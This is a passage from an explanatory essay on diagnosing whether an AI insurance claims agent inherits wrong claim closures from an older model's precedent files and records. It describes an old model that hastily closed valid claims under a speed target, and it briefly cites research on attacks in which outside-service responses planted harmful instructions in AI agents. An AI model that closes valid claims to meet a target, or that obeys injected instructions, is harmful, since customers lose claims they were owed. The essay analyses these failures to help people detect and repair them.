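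For the study's main model, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. The model was small and the questions were factual, so these rates don't apply directly to an insurance agent. An agent can also follow a precedent without citing it, so a missing citation doesn't rule out carryover.

Citation counts can also mislead. If 85% of wrong closures cite an old precedent, the auditors should check what share of correct decisions do. If that is also 85%, the citations don't help explain the errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a collection of successful attacks on AI agents and found that responses from outside services had delivered the harmful instructions in 84.9% of them. But such responses carried the instructions in 84.6% of the labeled test tasks, so the high share reflected the test's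 design.

Copied phrasing has a similar weakness as evidence. The new model may write "Closed as abandoned" because it read the March entry, or because insurers often use those words. In Khan and Bhuyan's study, the four chosen words reappeared in 60% to 74% of new answers even when the researchers had pasted nothing, because the model tended to phrase its answer the same way. An odd detail, such as the old model's misspelling of a plumbing firm's name, is better evidence that the new model used the old text.

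Even then, it may have copied the words without copying the decision, much as DeepSeek did with the small Qwen model's short shopping queries.

If wrong closures fall as the office replaces old records, that is stronger evidence that the records were the cause. But offices often start replacing records after a bad audit, when staff may also be watching the agent more closely. The rate may also fall because winter, when burst pipes are more common, has ended, or because the difficult claims left over from the swap have closed. If the rate stays flat, the reason may be that the new model has already filled the store with its own hasty closures.

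The office can strengthen this evidence by replacing the precedents for one kind of claim at a time, in random order, such as theft in September, pipes in October and storm damage in November. If wrong closures for each kind fall when that kind's precedents are replaced, and not before, a general change in staff or season is unlikely to explain the drop.

Several clues that agree can justify raising or lowering the estimate of carryover in the probability calculation, but they are a poor substitute for running the new model with and without the old state.

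### Whether carryover is an organizational cause

A manager might object that this effort rests on a false distinction. The insurer owns the prompt, the precedent file and the monthly job that fills the file, so if these keep the wrong closures going, the organization is the cause, as the auditors said after the ordinary swap.

The manager is right about responsibility. The insurer chose what its agent reads, and a customer who has lost a valid claim won't care which file was involved. But the auditors said only that the speed target caused the closures.

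If "organizational cause" covers everything the insurer owns, nearly any fault that remains after a swap has an organizational cause by definition, because only the model changed. The auditors would then learn nothing new from the swap, and it wouldn't help them choose between changing the target and rebuilding the file.

It is more useful to ask three separate questions. For the carryover case with E at 11%, the answers would be:

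| Question | Evidence | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| What started the drift? | Arm E and the dated records | The old model overlooked emailed invoices while working under the ten-day target |
| What maintains it? | The difference between B and C | The precedent file and other kept material |
| What would stop it? | The rate with the repair in place, here C | Rebuilding the files, and changing the monthly job so that it doesn't fill them with hasty closures again |

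The speed target may belong in the first answer, since the old model might have found the emails if it had been given more time. The target also shaped the monthly job. But relaxing it lowers the rate by only one point for a new model with clean files.

An experiment by Liu and others, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, shows how much a model's recorded history alone can affect its behavior. Models played a repeated game in which they could cooperate or act selfishly, with 80 past rounds in their history. One model cooperated only 6.9% of the time. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 recorded rounds with invented cooperative ones, the rate rose to 97.4%. Changing the record was enough to restore cooperation in this model, whatever had first led it to stop cooperating. Weaker models improved less.

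The objection has more force where poor record-keeping or weak oversight allowed the drift to become established. The insurer stopped checking closures after the first 200 looked sound, selected precedents by speed, and never recorded who wrote them. A more careful office with the same old model and the same target might have caught the March mistake before it became an example for later claims. Weak oversight is therefore part of what maintains the drift. If the insurer rebuilds the files and changes nothing else, the next model's mistakes will probably accumulate in the same way.

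If the insurer deletes customers' emails once the agent has summarized them, its errors are also harder to undo, whatever caused them. Goyal and Ray reached their target for repairing inherited notes only when they still had the original history.

These are real organizational failings, but they need different remedies from a bad speed target, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The office can test oversight by asking adjusters to review a sample of the old model's early closures, using only the material a reviewer would have had at the time. If they catch most of the mistakes, restoring the human check would probably have kept those closures out of the precedent file. If they miss the mistakes because the summaries leave out the customers' emails, adding a reviewer won't help until reviewers can see the original emails.
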